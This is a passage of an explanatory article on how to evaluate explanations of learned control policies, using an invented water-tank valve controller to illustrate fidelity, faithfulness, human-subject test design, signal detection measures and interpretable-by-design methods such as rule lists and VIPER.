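# How to judge explanations of learned control policies: examples, behaviour over time and summaries of the whole

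## What is a learned control policy, and what is an explanation of one?

A learned control policy, or controller, is a rule for choosing actions that is learned through training rather than written by a programmer. While a system runs, the policy repeatedly takes in a description of it, such as the joint angles of a robot arm or the temperatures in a building, and returns an action. Most of these policies are neural networks, which are functions with many numbers that training adjusts. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) lists attempts to explain controllers for traffic lights, heating and ventilation, and power system emergencies.

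People want explanations because they cannot interpret the numbers inside a network. An explanation of a controller is information that helps a person understand how it arrives at its actions. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) adds in its concept paper on machine learning in aviation that this information should be understandable, reliable, relevant, suitably detailed and timely.

### A tank and its valve

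An invented example makes the vocabulary easier to hold on to. Water flows into a tank at a rate that nobody at the plant can influence, and a controller sets the opening of the outlet valve. Ten steps of one run look like this (the tank, the controller and all the numbers are made up):

| Step | Level h (%) | Inflow | Valve opening (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | low | 0 |
| 2 | 38 | low | 0 |
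| 3 | 46 | low | 50 |
| 4 | 52 | high | 50 |
| 5 | 58 | high | 100 |
| 6 | 64 | high | 100 |
| 7 | 72 | high | 100 |
| 8 | 66 | low | 50 |
| 9 | 57 | low | 50 |
| 10 | 48 | low | 50 |

Suppose a trained network produces these openings, and its behaviour exactly matches a short rule. The valve stays shut below a level of 40%, is half open from 40% to 70%, and opens fully above 70%. When the inflow is high, it opens fully as soon as the level passes 55%. Real controllers rarely come with such a rule, but here the reader can check any proposed explanation against it.

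### State, action, reward and Q-value

The standard terms come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical signal. The *state* is the condition of the system at one moment, here the level and the inflow. The *action* is the controller's output, a valve opening of 0, 50 or 100%. The *policy*, usually written π, maps states to actions, so π(58%, high) = 100. Some policies are partly random and assign each action a probability, π(a | s), instead of picking one. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions in a single run, so the table shows one trajectory of ten steps.

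Sensors often show only part of the state, and what they show is then called an *observation*. The difference matters even in the toy example, where a controller that received the level but not the inflow could hardly tell step 6 (64%) from step 8 (66%), yet the valve is fully open at one and half open at the other.

A *reward* is a number that scores the result of each action. The tank's designer might give one point for every step at which the level is in a safe band and deduct many points for an overflow. Training aims for a high *return*, which is the total reward over time. Most methods multiply each reward by a discount factor γ for every step of delay, so later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a penalty of 10 three steps ahead counts as 10 × 0.9³ = 7.29 now.

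The *Q-value* of an action, Q(s, a), is the return to expect from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. It is a forecast, and it covers everything that comes after the action as well as the action's immediate result. At step 5 the level of 58% looks harmless, but three steps of high inflow have yet to play out, and a good forecast would probably rate "fully open" above "half open" for that reason. One common algorithm, Q-learning, builds up such forecasts by small corrections:

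Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, and α sets the size of the correction. If the current estimate is 5, the reward is 1, the best estimate in the next state is 6, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.1, then the bracket is 1 + 0.9 × 6 − 5 = 1.4, and the new estimate is 5 + 0.1 × 1.4 = 5.14. After many such updates, the controller can take the action with the highest Q-value.

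Many controllers are trained without a reward function. In behaviour cloning, as the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes it, engineers collect demonstrations from an expert, such as the logs of a human operator, and adjust a network until its actions match the expert's. A valve controller cloned this way therefore contains no Q-values, and someone would have to estimate them separately before explaining its actions in terms of expected reward.

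### How control differs from classifying images

Many explanation methods were developed for image classifiers, and they carry over imperfectly to control policies. Unlike a classifier's label, a controller's action changes the inputs it receives later. If the valve had stayed half open at step 5, the level at step 6 would have been above 64%, and the rest of the table would have been different. The cause of a bad outcome may therefore lie several steps back. If the tank had overflowed at step 7, an engineer might learn more by asking about step 4, when the inflow was already high and the valve was still only half open, than about step 7, when the valve was as open as it could be.

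Errors also build up. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) describes how an early mistake by a cloned controller can carry a robot into a state that its demonstrator rarely visited, where another mistake is more likely. States unlike those in the training data are called *out-of-distribution situations*, and a controller can reach them without any outside disturbance. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) distinguishes the error on states that the expert visited from the error over a full run, in which the controller's own actions determine what comes next. The second can be exponentially larger than the first. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that the error can grow exponentially with the length of the run even when the system is stable, because of feedback between the system and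 an imperfect policy. Expert data that covers the possible states well avoids this growth. If people have checked an explanation only on states like those the expert visited, they haven't tested it where the controller is more likely to make mistakes.

The third difference is that control often has no single correct action. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) starts from the problem that one observation may allow several valid actions. A robot can pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, and a policy that averages the two drives into it. At the tank, opening the valve halfway early and opening it fully a little later might both keep the level safe. An image usually has a label to check the answer against, but a valve opening does not, so a supervisor's disagreement with an action does not by itself show a fault.

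An explanation can also describe the wrong policy. *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (2025) distinguishes the policy a human teacher meant to convey, the noisier one the teacher actually followed, and the one the robot learned. People can easily explain a controller's action with the reasons a sensible operator would have had, but such an explanation may describe the teacher's intentions well and still barely describe the controller.

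### One action or the whole policy

The most widely used distinction in the field is between *local* explanations, which concern one decision, and *global* explanations, which concern the policy in general. "The valve opened fully at step 5 because the inflow was high and the level was above 55%" is local. The rule given with the table is global. Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez (2025), in *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI*, note that a global explanation is necessarily the less detailed of the two, and they sort local explanations by the questions these can answer. Besides "why?" there is "why not?", and there are hypothetical questions, which the tank can illustrate:

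- *What if* the inflow had been low at step 5? The valve would have stood half open.
- *How to be* half open at step 6? Either the inflow turns low, or the level drops to 55% or a little under.
- *How to still be* fully open at step 6? Any level above 55% will do, as long as the inflow stays high.

Someone can explain single actions correctly without knowing the whole policy. They could explain all ten steps of the run and never discover that the valve opens fully when the level is above 70% and the inflow is low, because the run contains no such state. The level does pass 70% at step 7, but the inflow is high then, and either condition is enough to open the valve. Both reasons therefore have perfect fidelity at that step, meaning that they imply the action the controller takes. We still don't know whether they are faithful, meaning that they are the reasons that produced the action. The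 global rule is also incomplete as an explanation, because an operator can't tell from it which condition is causing the current action.

The two categories overlap. A controller built as a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no tests, shows the whole policy, and anyone can also trace a single action through its branches. Saulières classes such trees as explanations of the policy and treats the explanation of each action as a by-product. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022), in an earlier survey also called *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, instead divide the field into explanations of the immediate context of an action, of the training experiences and objectives behind it, and of long-term behaviour. Explanations also differ in whether they come from a structure the controller itself uses to decide (pre-hoc here, "intrinsic" in *TREX* (2026) and in most surveys) or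 from analysis afterwards (post-hoc).

An explanation can cover a single action, a stretch of behaviour or the whole policy, but researchers have largely overlooked stretches of behaviour. Saulières counts 176 works that explain policies, 90 that explain actions and only 13 that explain a particular sequence of interactions. He suspects the influence of work on classifiers, where an explanation covers either one decision or the whole model. That seems right, since a classifier has no sequences to explain. But sequences are most of what a plant operator watching the valve has to explain.

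Three kinds of explanation matter most for controllers.

An explanation by *past examples* explains an action by comparing the present situation with a similar stored one, called a *prototype*. At step 9 of the tank run, such an explanation might show step 3, which also had low inflow, a middling level and a half-open valve.

*Accounts of behaviour over time* divide a trajectory into stretches and give a reason for each change from one to the next. For the tank, the account is that the policy kept the valve shut while the level was low, opened it halfway as the level rose, opened it fully during the surge from step 5 to step 7, and returned it to half open once the inflow fell.

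*Summaries of overall behaviour* describe what a controller does across the situations it could face. They either show a few selected moments or divide the situations into *regimes*, sets in which the controller behaves in one recognisable way. The tank's controller has three regimes (shut, half open and fully open), and the useful part of the summary is where the boundaries between them lie and how a high inflow shifts one of those boundaries.

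### Who needs the explanation

EASA groups the people who need explanations by whether they develop a system, certify it, operate with it (as flight crew and air traffic controllers do) or analyse afterwards what it did. According to EASA, developers and investigators want a detailed view of the system's inner workings. Flight crew in the cockpit may find that detail unintelligible, and EASA says operators want explanations suited to the task in hand.

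A *developer* wants to find the boundaries of the model, the regions of the state space where it performs badly, and the biases it has picked up from its data. For the tank, the developer would ask about states absent from the table, such as a level above 70% with low inflow, or a level below 40% with high inflow. Summaries help if they include the rare cases, and a developer can spend an afternoon studying them.

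An *operator*, a person who supervises or works with a controller as part of a job, has seconds or minutes to use an explanation. In human-AI teaming, the middle category of EASA's scheme, the system may select and carry out actions by itself while the human keeps full oversight and can override it at any time, so the human has to anticipate what the system will do. At step 8 the valve closes from 100% to 50% although the level, at 66%, is higher than when the valve first opened fully. This looks like a malfunction to an operator who has not noticed the drop in inflow, and the natural response would be to take over. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021), a paper on a draft transparency standard for autonomous systems, proposes that users should be able to ask "why did you do that?" and, at a more demanding level, "what would you do if...?". Answers to questions of the second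 kind help a user build a *mental model*, a set of working beliefs about what the controller will do and why.

EASA also lists trust among the things explanations should give operators. Winfield and colleagues' description of explanations that both build and calibrate confidence is better, because an explanation of a poor controller should make its operator trust the controller less.

An *investigator* works after the run is over. According to Winfield and colleagues, the investigator needs a record of the events leading up to and during the accident and, ideally, of the system's internal decision process beforehand. They model this record on the flight data recorder. What the investigator can explain depends on what was recorded. In the tank example, step 8 would look inexplicable in a log of only levels and valve openings, but would make sense if the log also included the inflow reading.

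The balance between these needs may be shifting. In 2026 EASA opened a consultation on a new issue of its concept paper that covers reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", including operations where the human is remote or absent. With nobody at the controls to ask questions during the operation, more would depend on what developers learn beforehand and what the logs record.

People also move between roles. Winikoff and colleagues cite interviews by Hoffman and colleagues in which people took on the viewpoints of other roles at different times, and wanted general explanations that referred to particular cases. A plant operator who reviews last night's log after a near-overflow needs the same full record as an investigator, though a one-line reason was enough during the shift.

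## How can we tell whether an explanation has helped someone?

An explanation may match what a controller does, identify the real causes of its actions, or help a person predict or correct it. Researchers measure these separately because success at one is weak evidence of success at the others.

### Fidelity, faithfulness and comprehension

To measure *fidelity*, a researcher picks a set of states, works out which action the explanation predicts in each, and counts how often the controller takes that action. Suppose someone explains the tank's valve by the level alone, saying it is shut below 40%, half open from 40% to 55%, and fully open above 55%. This explanation is right at eight of the ten steps but wrong at steps 8 and 9, where the level is above 55% but the inflow is low. It would be right at every step of a run with high inflow throughout, so a fidelity figure means little unless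 we know which states were used to calculate it.

When actions vary continuously, researchers usually report the average size of the mismatch between the controller's actions and those of its surrogate, such as the mean squared error. A small average error doesn't guarantee that the surrogate can do the controller's job. *ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for turning a trained network into a short set of rules and compares it with other surrogates on nine simulated control tasks. In one task, making a one-legged robot hop, a decision tree with an error of 0.056 earned 17% of the original controller's reward, while a rule-based surrogate with a larger error, 0.077, earned 85%. The tree's small deviations had compounded over the run, as they do in cloned controllers.

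Even perfect fidelity does not guarantee *faithfulness*, because the reasons given may not be the ones that produced the action. If a lamp at the tank lights whenever the inflow is high, the explanation "The valve opened fully because the level was above 55% and the lamp was on" fits every run in which the lamp works, even though the network receives no signal from the lamp. An operator who believed this explanation would mispredict the valve's behaviour if the bulb failed.

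*Comprehension* is what a person can correctly predict, diagnose or decide about the controller. A printout of every number in the network, with the arithmetic for each action, is faithful and has perfect fidelity, but people would learn almost nothing from it. Comprehension can also be good when fidelity is poor. The rule "fully open above 70%, half open below" is wrong throughout a quiet week in which the level never reaches 40%, but an operator who is only worried about overflow might still make the right decisions with it.

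Faithfulness is the hardest of these to check. *A Survey of Evaluation Methods and Metrics for Explanations in Human–Robot Interaction*, by Wachowiak, Celiktutan and colleagues, points out that neither users' impressions nor their performance can establish it. The survey describes two partial checks by Dasgupta and colleagues. *Consistency* is how often two inputs with the same explanation lead to the same output. *Sufficiency* is whether the controller acts the same way wherever the stated reason applies. For example, the explanation at step 5 was "fully open because the level is above 55%". The level is also above 55% at steps 6 to 9, but the valve is fully open at only two of those four steps. If the explanation adds the high inflow, it applies at steps 6 and 7, and the valve is fully open at both. The lamp explanation would pass these checks too. To show that it is unfaithful, someone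 has to switch the lamp without changing the inflow and watch whether the valve moves.

Some researchers score explanations separately on the action and the intent they describe. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example from a simulated rescue task in which an engineer moves south. An explanation that the engineer is heading for a room with rubble gets credit for both action and intent. An explanation that the engineer is heading for an unexplored room gets the intent wrong, because this policy prioritises rubble.

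### Three levels of test

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) introduced the usual scheme for classifying evaluations. A *functionally grounded* evaluation measures a formal property, such as the depth of a decision tree, without involving people. In a *human-grounded* evaluation, people, often without special training, do a simplified task. They might predict a model's output from an input and an explanation (forward simulation), or say what would have to change for the output to be different (counterfactual simulation). In an *application-grounded* evaluation, the intended users do all or part of the real job, such as doctors making diagnoses.

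Tests become much more expensive along this scale. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider tests without people most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the kind of model in question. They also accept them for methods at an early stage, or where an experiment on people would be unethical. They think a simplified task should keep whatever matters in the real one.

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) shows why it is difficult to tell whether an explanation has helped someone. In its experiments, a simulated AI judged whether the fat content of each of 24 photographed meals was above a certain percentage, and it was wrong about a quarter of them. Participants in one experiment predicted the AI's answers, while those in another made the judgements themselves with the AI's advice. The explanations were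 either pictures of similar meals or a list of the ingredients the AI had recognised. People who predicted the AI's answers preferred the pictures and trusted them more, while people who made the judgements themselves preferred the lists and trusted those more. Yet the people making the judgements were better at recognising the AI's errors when they had the pictures.

Buçinca and colleagues expected a gap of this kind because a prediction task forces people to study the explanation, whereas someone making a decision can ignore it. Their study used meals rather than controllers, and each judgement was independent of the others. But an operator in a control room has more to look at than a photograph and a list, so the gap could well be wider there.

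### Tasks with right answers

Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, complain that researchers routinely evaluate explained controllers without consulting people, and that those who do consult people mostly ask for opinions. A *subjective* measure is a person's own report of understanding, confidence or satisfaction, while an *objective* measure scores what the person does. Gyevnar and Towers argue that ratings can depend on who answers and how the question is worded. They also say that researchers borrow questionnaires without a grounding in survey design, then declare success without testing the explanation on its audience and for its purpose. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) provide direct evidence for their concern about ratings in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*,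 which found no correlation between how well people said they understood an explanation and how accurately they used it.

Gyevnar and Towers want to measure *actionability*, an explanation's ability to change what people do. People can also change for the worse, so the measurement needs a task with a right answer, and several such tasks exist.

Asking participants to *predict the next action* is easy to score and works for almost any controller. But the answer can be easy to guess. The tank's valve is half open at five of the ten steps, so a participant who always answers "half open" scores 50%. Gyevnar and Towers add that controllers often take hundreds or thousands of actions to reach a goal, so a correct guess about one of them reveals little about the plan. The task also can't be used to test any explanation that mentions the next action, however useful that explanation might be at work.

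To test whether an explanation helps people identify a controller's goal, researchers train several controllers with different rewards and ask participants to pick the goal that a given controller pursues. One valve controller might be trained to keep the level in a safe band, and another to move the valve as seldom as possible. A participant can answer correctly and still not know where the controller will fall short of its goal. Gyevnar and Towers also suggest asking about sub-goals, the aims of the next few actions, but they know of no objective way to determine a controller's true sub-goal.

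One way to test whether participants can anticipate failure is to show them the start of a run and ask whether it will end badly. This is close to what an operator needs to do. But participants may correctly predict a failure without understanding the controller, either because they recognise a hard situation, such as a flood, or because they predict failure every time.

We can test whether an explanation helps someone choose the better of two controllers. Anyone who has to approve one of two systems needs to be able to do this. But people can choose correctly just because they saw the other controller make one visible mistake, and a correct choice doesn't show that they know the weaknesses of the one they chose.

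A researcher might test whether an explanation helps people find faults by planting a defect in a controller, such as ignoring the inflow whenever the level is below 60%, and asking participants to locate it. Participants in such a test know that there is a defect to find, which operators on a real shift would not be told.

*Decide when to intervene.* This task is judged by the result of the run, which depends on the person's timing as well as their understanding. A good result may still come from the person's own skill, or from a controller that needed no help, rather than the explanation. An intervention also changes the run, so only a simulator can show what would have happened without it. To find out what people knew at the time, researchers can interrupt the run and question them. Wachowiak and colleagues recommend considering this technique, which comes from research on situation awareness.

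Gyevnar and Towers would keep ratings, which show what people prefer and may help predict whether they will adopt a system. Ratings are more useful alongside objective scores, because researchers can then check whether confident people are also right. This check matters because an explanation that leaves people confident but wrong can do more harm than no explanation.

### What to compare with

A score of 70% on any of these tasks means little by itself. Gyevnar and Towers recommend that every study include a group that gets no explanation, to check whether people can already do the task by guessing or from general knowledge. Buçinca and colleagues had one group that saw the AI's advice without explanations and another that worked without the AI. Having both groups lets a researcher separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the advice.

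People who get an explanation may differ from the no-explanation group for reasons unrelated to its content, because having something to read may make them look longer at the screen or take the task more seriously. A study can control for this by giving another group an *uninformative explanation of equal length*. For the tank, it could be "The network computed this valve opening from the sensor readings that it received at this step", which is true at every step and so tells the reader nothing about any particular one. *Interpretable Models for Understanding Immersive Simulations* (2019) reports a control of this sort. Participants labelled 53% of the test cases correctly when guided by a random model and up to 83% when guided by the best model, although the study covered only two instances of the simulation.

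Tests of controller explanations also need a group that sees plain video of the controller or, for the tank, a replay of levels and valve openings. Many explanations show people extra behaviour along with the reasons for it, and people learn from watching. In the experiment by Towers and colleagues, the most successful of four explanations was itself a video clip. If people who see an annotated replay do better than the no-explanation group but no better than people who see the same replay without annotations, the annotations added nothing. All the groups should have the same amount of time.

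Doshi-Velez and Kim consider explanations written by people an important baseline for tests with real users. An automatic explanation of the valve that helps more than no explanation may still be much worse than a sentence from an experienced colleague.

### Catching failures, or merely expecting them

Suppose two groups, each given a different explanation of the controller, watch the opening minutes of 20 tank runs and flag the runs they expect to fail. Ten of the 20 runs will end in an overflow. All the figures are invented.

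| Group | Failures flagged (of 10) | Safe runs flagged (of 10) | Correct answers | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 5 | 65% | 0.84 |
| B | 6 | 1 | 75% | 1.53 |

Group A caught more failures but also flagged half of the safe runs. Counting only the failures caught would make group A's explanation look better because it would leave out these false alarms.

The measure d′ ("d-prime") comes from signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they raise the alarm. Imagine that each run makes a viewer somewhat uneasy, and that runs heading for failure do so more on average. The viewer flags every run that causes more unease than some personal threshold. If unease follows a bell curve of the same width for safe and failing runs, d′ is the distance between the two peaks, measured in standard deviations:

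d′ = z(share of failures flagged) − z(share of safe runs flagged)

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. A share of 0.5 gives 0, 0.8 gives 0.84, 0.6 gives 0.25 and 0.1 gives −1.28. Group A therefore has 0.84 − 0 = 0.84, and group B has 0.25 − (−1.28) = 1.53.

Someone who flagged eight failures and eight safe runs would catch as many failures as group A and have a d′ of zero. An explanation that merely makes people nervous has a similar effect, because they flag more safe runs as well as more failures. Group B distinguishes failing runs from safe ones better but has a stricter threshold for flagging them. If it relaxed that threshold until it also flagged half of the safe runs, then under the model it would catch about 94% of the failures.

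Group A's decisions may still be better for a particular plant. It missed two failures and raised five false alarms, against four and one for group B, so its decisions do less harm overall if a missed overflow is more than twice as bad as a needless intervention. If failures were rare, say 10 in 1,000 runs, the same rates would give group A 495 false alarms and group B 99, and a missed overflow would have to be about 200 times as bad for group A's decisions to be better. With only twenty runs, one more false alarm would also lower group B's d′ from 1.53 to about 1.1, so a real study needs many more judgements, and it should report hits and false alarms as well as d′.

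### Can anything stand in for the people?

Experiments with people are slow and expensive. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) propose two measurements that need no participants. They use the time a policy takes to compute one action as a proxy for the effort of working out that action by hand, and the policy's size in bytes as a proxy for the effort of reading all of it. They first rewrite every policy as plain, step-by-step code. Without this rewriting, policies of the same type got nearly the same scores however many parameters they had.

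The two measurements can disagree. Decision trees scored as easier than small neural networks by running time, but a network could score as easier than a tree by size, because the branches a tree doesn't use for an action add to its size but not to its running time. Kohler and colleagues recruited no participants and rely on their results agreeing with earlier user studies, which dealt with classifiers.

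*Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) gives stronger evidence for counting computational steps. Its 1,000 participants worked through a classifier by hand and then said what it would output after a small change to the input. As the number of operations rose, people took longer and made more mistakes. In one of the study's decision trees, one input needs 17 operations and another 32, so the difficulty depends on the input as well as the model. The paper also cites experiments by Lage and colleagues, with 900 participants, in which more complex rules slowed people down but did not significantly affect their accuracy.

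So some evidence supports using running time to measure how hard it is to calculate an output by hand, but that is a small part of comprehension. For example, a surrogate for the tank's controller that ignored the inflow would be smaller and faster than the full rule, but it would mislead the operator at step 8.

Other researchers use large language models, the systems behind chatbots, as judges. *ORCAID* used six of these models to compare its rules with decision trees and with another rule-based surrogate. The candidates were labelled "Model A" and "Model B", and the judges scored each from 1 to 5 on 15 questions. On Mountain Car, in which a car must gather speed to climb out of a valley, ORCAID's rules averaged 4.3 and the decision tree 2.1. On Half Cheetah, a simulated running robot, the tree scored slightly higher, 3.0 to 2.6.

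Several of the questions favour small explanations. They are about whether the number of regions is minimal, whether there are too many parameters and whether a user could trace a decision in a few steps. In one comparison, the judges compared four short rules with a tree of more than 200 lines. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues had already reported the parameter count, so the marks partly repeat it. They leave to future work whether the marks agree with those of human judges.

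Studies that compare a language model's scores with people's have found different levels of agreement. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of LLMs for explainable deep reinforcement learning*, Belouadah, Ruiz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) had people and a language model mark written explanations of two simulated controllers. The marks agreed closely, with a weighted kappa of 0.77 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect) and a rank correlation of 0.88. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (2026), from a neighbouring field, reports a correlation of only 0.497 between the scores of 15 people and those of a language model. They scored responses against written descriptions of objectives, using a marking scheme and examples.

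Even perfect agreement between a language model and human raters would not show that an explanation had helped someone. Belouadah and colleagues' raters judged whether a text was logically consistent and whether it matched a separate analysis of which inputs had influenced the action. They did not have to predict what a controller would do. People's ratings of an explanation can be a poor guide to what they can do with it, and a language model's ratings have the same weakness if they reproduce human ones.

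A more promising design tests whether a language model can use the explanation. Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023), in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, study controllers written as short programs for a strategy game. One model explains the program in ordinary language, and another tries to rebuild the program from the explanation. The score is how closely the rebuilt program's behaviour matches the original's. Scores fell as Bashir and colleagues padded the programs with useless code, which suggests that the method detects at least that kind of obscurity. But they tested the method on scrambled and padded programs and did not compare its scores with how well people understood the explanations. They warn that a model may draw on knowledge that the intended audience lacks, and they still regard user studies as the gold standard. Their experiments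 used GPT-4, and a stronger model might rebuild a program from an explanation that most people could not follow.

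## Should the explanation be built into the controller or added afterwards?

An engineer can restrict a controller to a form that people can read, or train whatever works best and explain it afterwards. Most explained controllers follow one of four designs:

| Design | What the engineer trains | What acts at run time | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable policy | Rules, a tree or a short list of example states | The readable policy | The policy itself |
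| Wrapper | A network, then a readable final stage for it | The frozen network followed by the readable stage | The final stage at work |
| Surrogate | A network, then a simpler model that imitates it | The network | The simpler model |
| Attribution | A network | The network | A score for each input |

### How the four designs work

Shahnazari, Ayyoubzadeh and Keshtparvar (2025), in *BASIL*, train a policy in readable form, as an ordered list of if-then rules. Their program starts from random lists, tries them out in a simulator, and makes new lists by altering rules or splicing two lists together. A list scores well if it earns a high reward with few conditions. At run time the controller goes down the list and takes the action of the first rule whose conditions all hold. A list for the tank could be:

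1. If the inflow is high and the level is above 55%, open fully.
2. If the level is above 70%, open fully.
3. If the level is above 40%, open halfway.
4. Otherwise, stay shut.

At step 8 of the tank run, the level is 66% and inflow is low, so the first two rules do not apply and rule 3 opens the valve halfway. The user sees the same list of rules that the controller runs.

A readable policy can also consist of examples. Akrour, Tateo and Peters (2020), in *Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Interpretable Experts*, use a neural network to estimate values during training, but restrict the policy to a few states from past runs, each with an action attached. The policy gives each stored action aᵢ a weight wᵢ, which shrinks as the distance between the present state and the stored one grows, and on average it takes the action

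(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + 1)

Suppose the tank's controller has two stored states, one with the valve half open and a weight of 3, the other with the valve fully open and a weight of 1. The opening is (3 × 50 + 1 × 100) / 5 = 50%. In a state far from both, the weights might drop to 0.03 and 0.01, and the opening would be 2.4%. The extra 1 in the formula pulls the action towards zero when no stored state is close, and the user can see from the low weights that the situation is unfamiliar. At the tank, zero means a shut valve, so a designer would want a different default. A policy of this kind with as few as ten stored states learned to make a simulated robot walk, although the robot's state consists of 28 numbers.

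To build a wrapper, the engineer trains an ordinary network, freezes it, and replaces its last layer with a readable stage trained to produce the same actions. In PW-Net, a wrapper based on prototypes, this stage compares the present situation with stored ones. The frozen layers still convert each observation into the numbers being compared, so the user can follow the comparison but not how the network arrived at those numbers.

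To build a surrogate, an engineer records the network's actions in many states and trains a simpler model to reproduce those actions. The network still chooses the actions, and the simpler model is only shown to the user. An attribution method needs no second model. It scores how much each input contributed to a particular action. When the input is an image, the scores form a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that contributed most.

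### Is a wrapper built in or added afterwards?

Researchers disagree about whether to call PW-Net interpretable by design or post-hoc. Kenny and colleagues introduced it in *Towards Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-Friendly Prototypes* as an "interpretable-by-design" controller that is "forced to use" prototypes in its decisions. Vamshi and Yang (2026) build on PW-Net in *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* and write that it provides "post-hoc interpretability", although they also call prototype networks in general interpretable by design.

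The wrapper can reasonably be described either way, because the engineer adds it after training the network but it then helps to choose every action. Someone who has to rely on the explanation needs to know whether the deployed action passes through the explained structure. If it does, changing the structure can change the action. For example, removing a prototype from a deployed wrapper might make the valve open differently. A surrogate has no part in choosing the action, so deleting one of its branches changes only the explanation.

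By this test, a deployed wrapper gives a pre-hoc explanation, but only of its final stage. The answer depends on what the engineers deploy. If they kept the network's original last layer controlling the valve and ran the wrapper on a monitor beside it, the wrapper would be a surrogate.

### Rudin's case for building it in

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that people should use interpretable models for serious decisions instead of explaining opaque ones. If an explanation matched the original model everywhere, it would be an interpretable model, and nobody would need the original. A separate explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the user can't tell which cases those are.

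Such an explanation may also give the wrong reasons even when its predictions are right. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary system that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a model to its scores that included race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS may well not depend on race except through the correlation of race with age and criminal history. If so, ProPublica's model has the same flaw as the explanation based on the lamp beside the tank.

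Many people accept these risks because they believe an interpretable model must perform worse, which Rudin calls a myth, at least for data with meaningful variables. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team gained much more by interpreting the results, finding errors in the data and processing it again. Rudin says she has not yet found a high-stakes application that needs a complete black box, though she says one may exist. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) reports her proposal that nobody should use a black box for a decision that deeply affects people's lives unless they can prove that no interpretable model is similarly accurate.

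Rudin writes about predictions, but the argument is stronger for control. Akrour and colleagues point out that a simple policy can't imitate a complex one perfectly, and that the resulting loss in performance can grow with the square of the length of the run. The simple policy may also need a different strategy. A robot with a simple controller might do better to crawl than to imitate running badly, and it can discover this only if it learns the task directly.

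### What a readable controller costs

How much performance a readable policy loses depends on the task and on the form the engineer chooses. Linear policies, which multiply each input by a fixed number and add up the results, can't solve hard tasks, according to *Piecewise Linear Parametrization of Policies* (2024). But Akrour and colleagues report that their example-based policies matched neural networks on standard simulated robots.

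Scale is a harder problem. Shahnazari and colleagues tested their rule lists on balancing a pole, driving a car out of a valley and swinging up a two-link arm, each of which has only a handful of meaningful inputs. Akrour and colleagues measure closeness by the ordinary distance between states, which makes little sense for images, and they leave images to future work. A plant controller with a dozen named sensors is close to the kind of problem Rudin has in mind. For a controller that steers from a camera, which is much further from it, a wrapper may be the most an engineer can build in.

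People can also misread a structure that looks clear. Rule 3 in the list for the tank opens the valve halfway if the level is above 40%, but it applies only when the conditions of rules 1 and 2 are not met. An operator who read rule 3 alone would expect a half-open valve at step 7, where the valve is fully open. Names can mislead too. If "inflow" in the rules were an average over the past ten minutes, an operator who took it for the present inflow would expect the valve to react sooner than it does. In both cases the rules determine the action, so the explanation is faithful, but the operator still predicts the wrong valve position.

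Rudin's point about imperfect explanations also has limits. Errors in an explanation become a problem when nobody knows where they are. An operator who knows that engineers have thoroughly checked a surrogate at low inflow can use it in those conditions, even if it fails during a surge.

### VIPER: training a tree on the states that matter most

One way to get a readable controller without giving up the strengths of neural networks is to train a network first and let a decision tree learn from it. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, do this with an algorithm called VIPER:

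1. The trained network runs the system, and the program records each state with the network's action.
2. The program draws a training sample from the records, in which important states appear more often, and fits a decision tree to it.
3. The tree runs the system. The program records the states that the tree reaches, labels each with the action that the network would have taken, and adds them to the records.
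4. The program repeats steps 2 and 3 many times and keeps the tree that performs best in validation.

Step 3 comes from an older algorithm, DAgger. It is there because a tree, like any cloned controller, can drift into states that its teacher never visited. VIPER's addition is the weighting in step 2. The weight of a state s is

V(s) − min Q(s, a)

where V(s) is the return to expect if the network stays in control, and the minimum runs over all the available actions. The weight is therefore the cost of the worst possible mistake in that state. Here are two states from the tank run, with invented Q-values:

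| State | Shut | Half open | Fully open | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 5 (58%, high inflow) | −20 | 4 | 10 | 10 − (−20) = 30 |
| Step 3 (46%, low inflow) | 9.5 | 10 | 9 | 10 − 9 = 1 |

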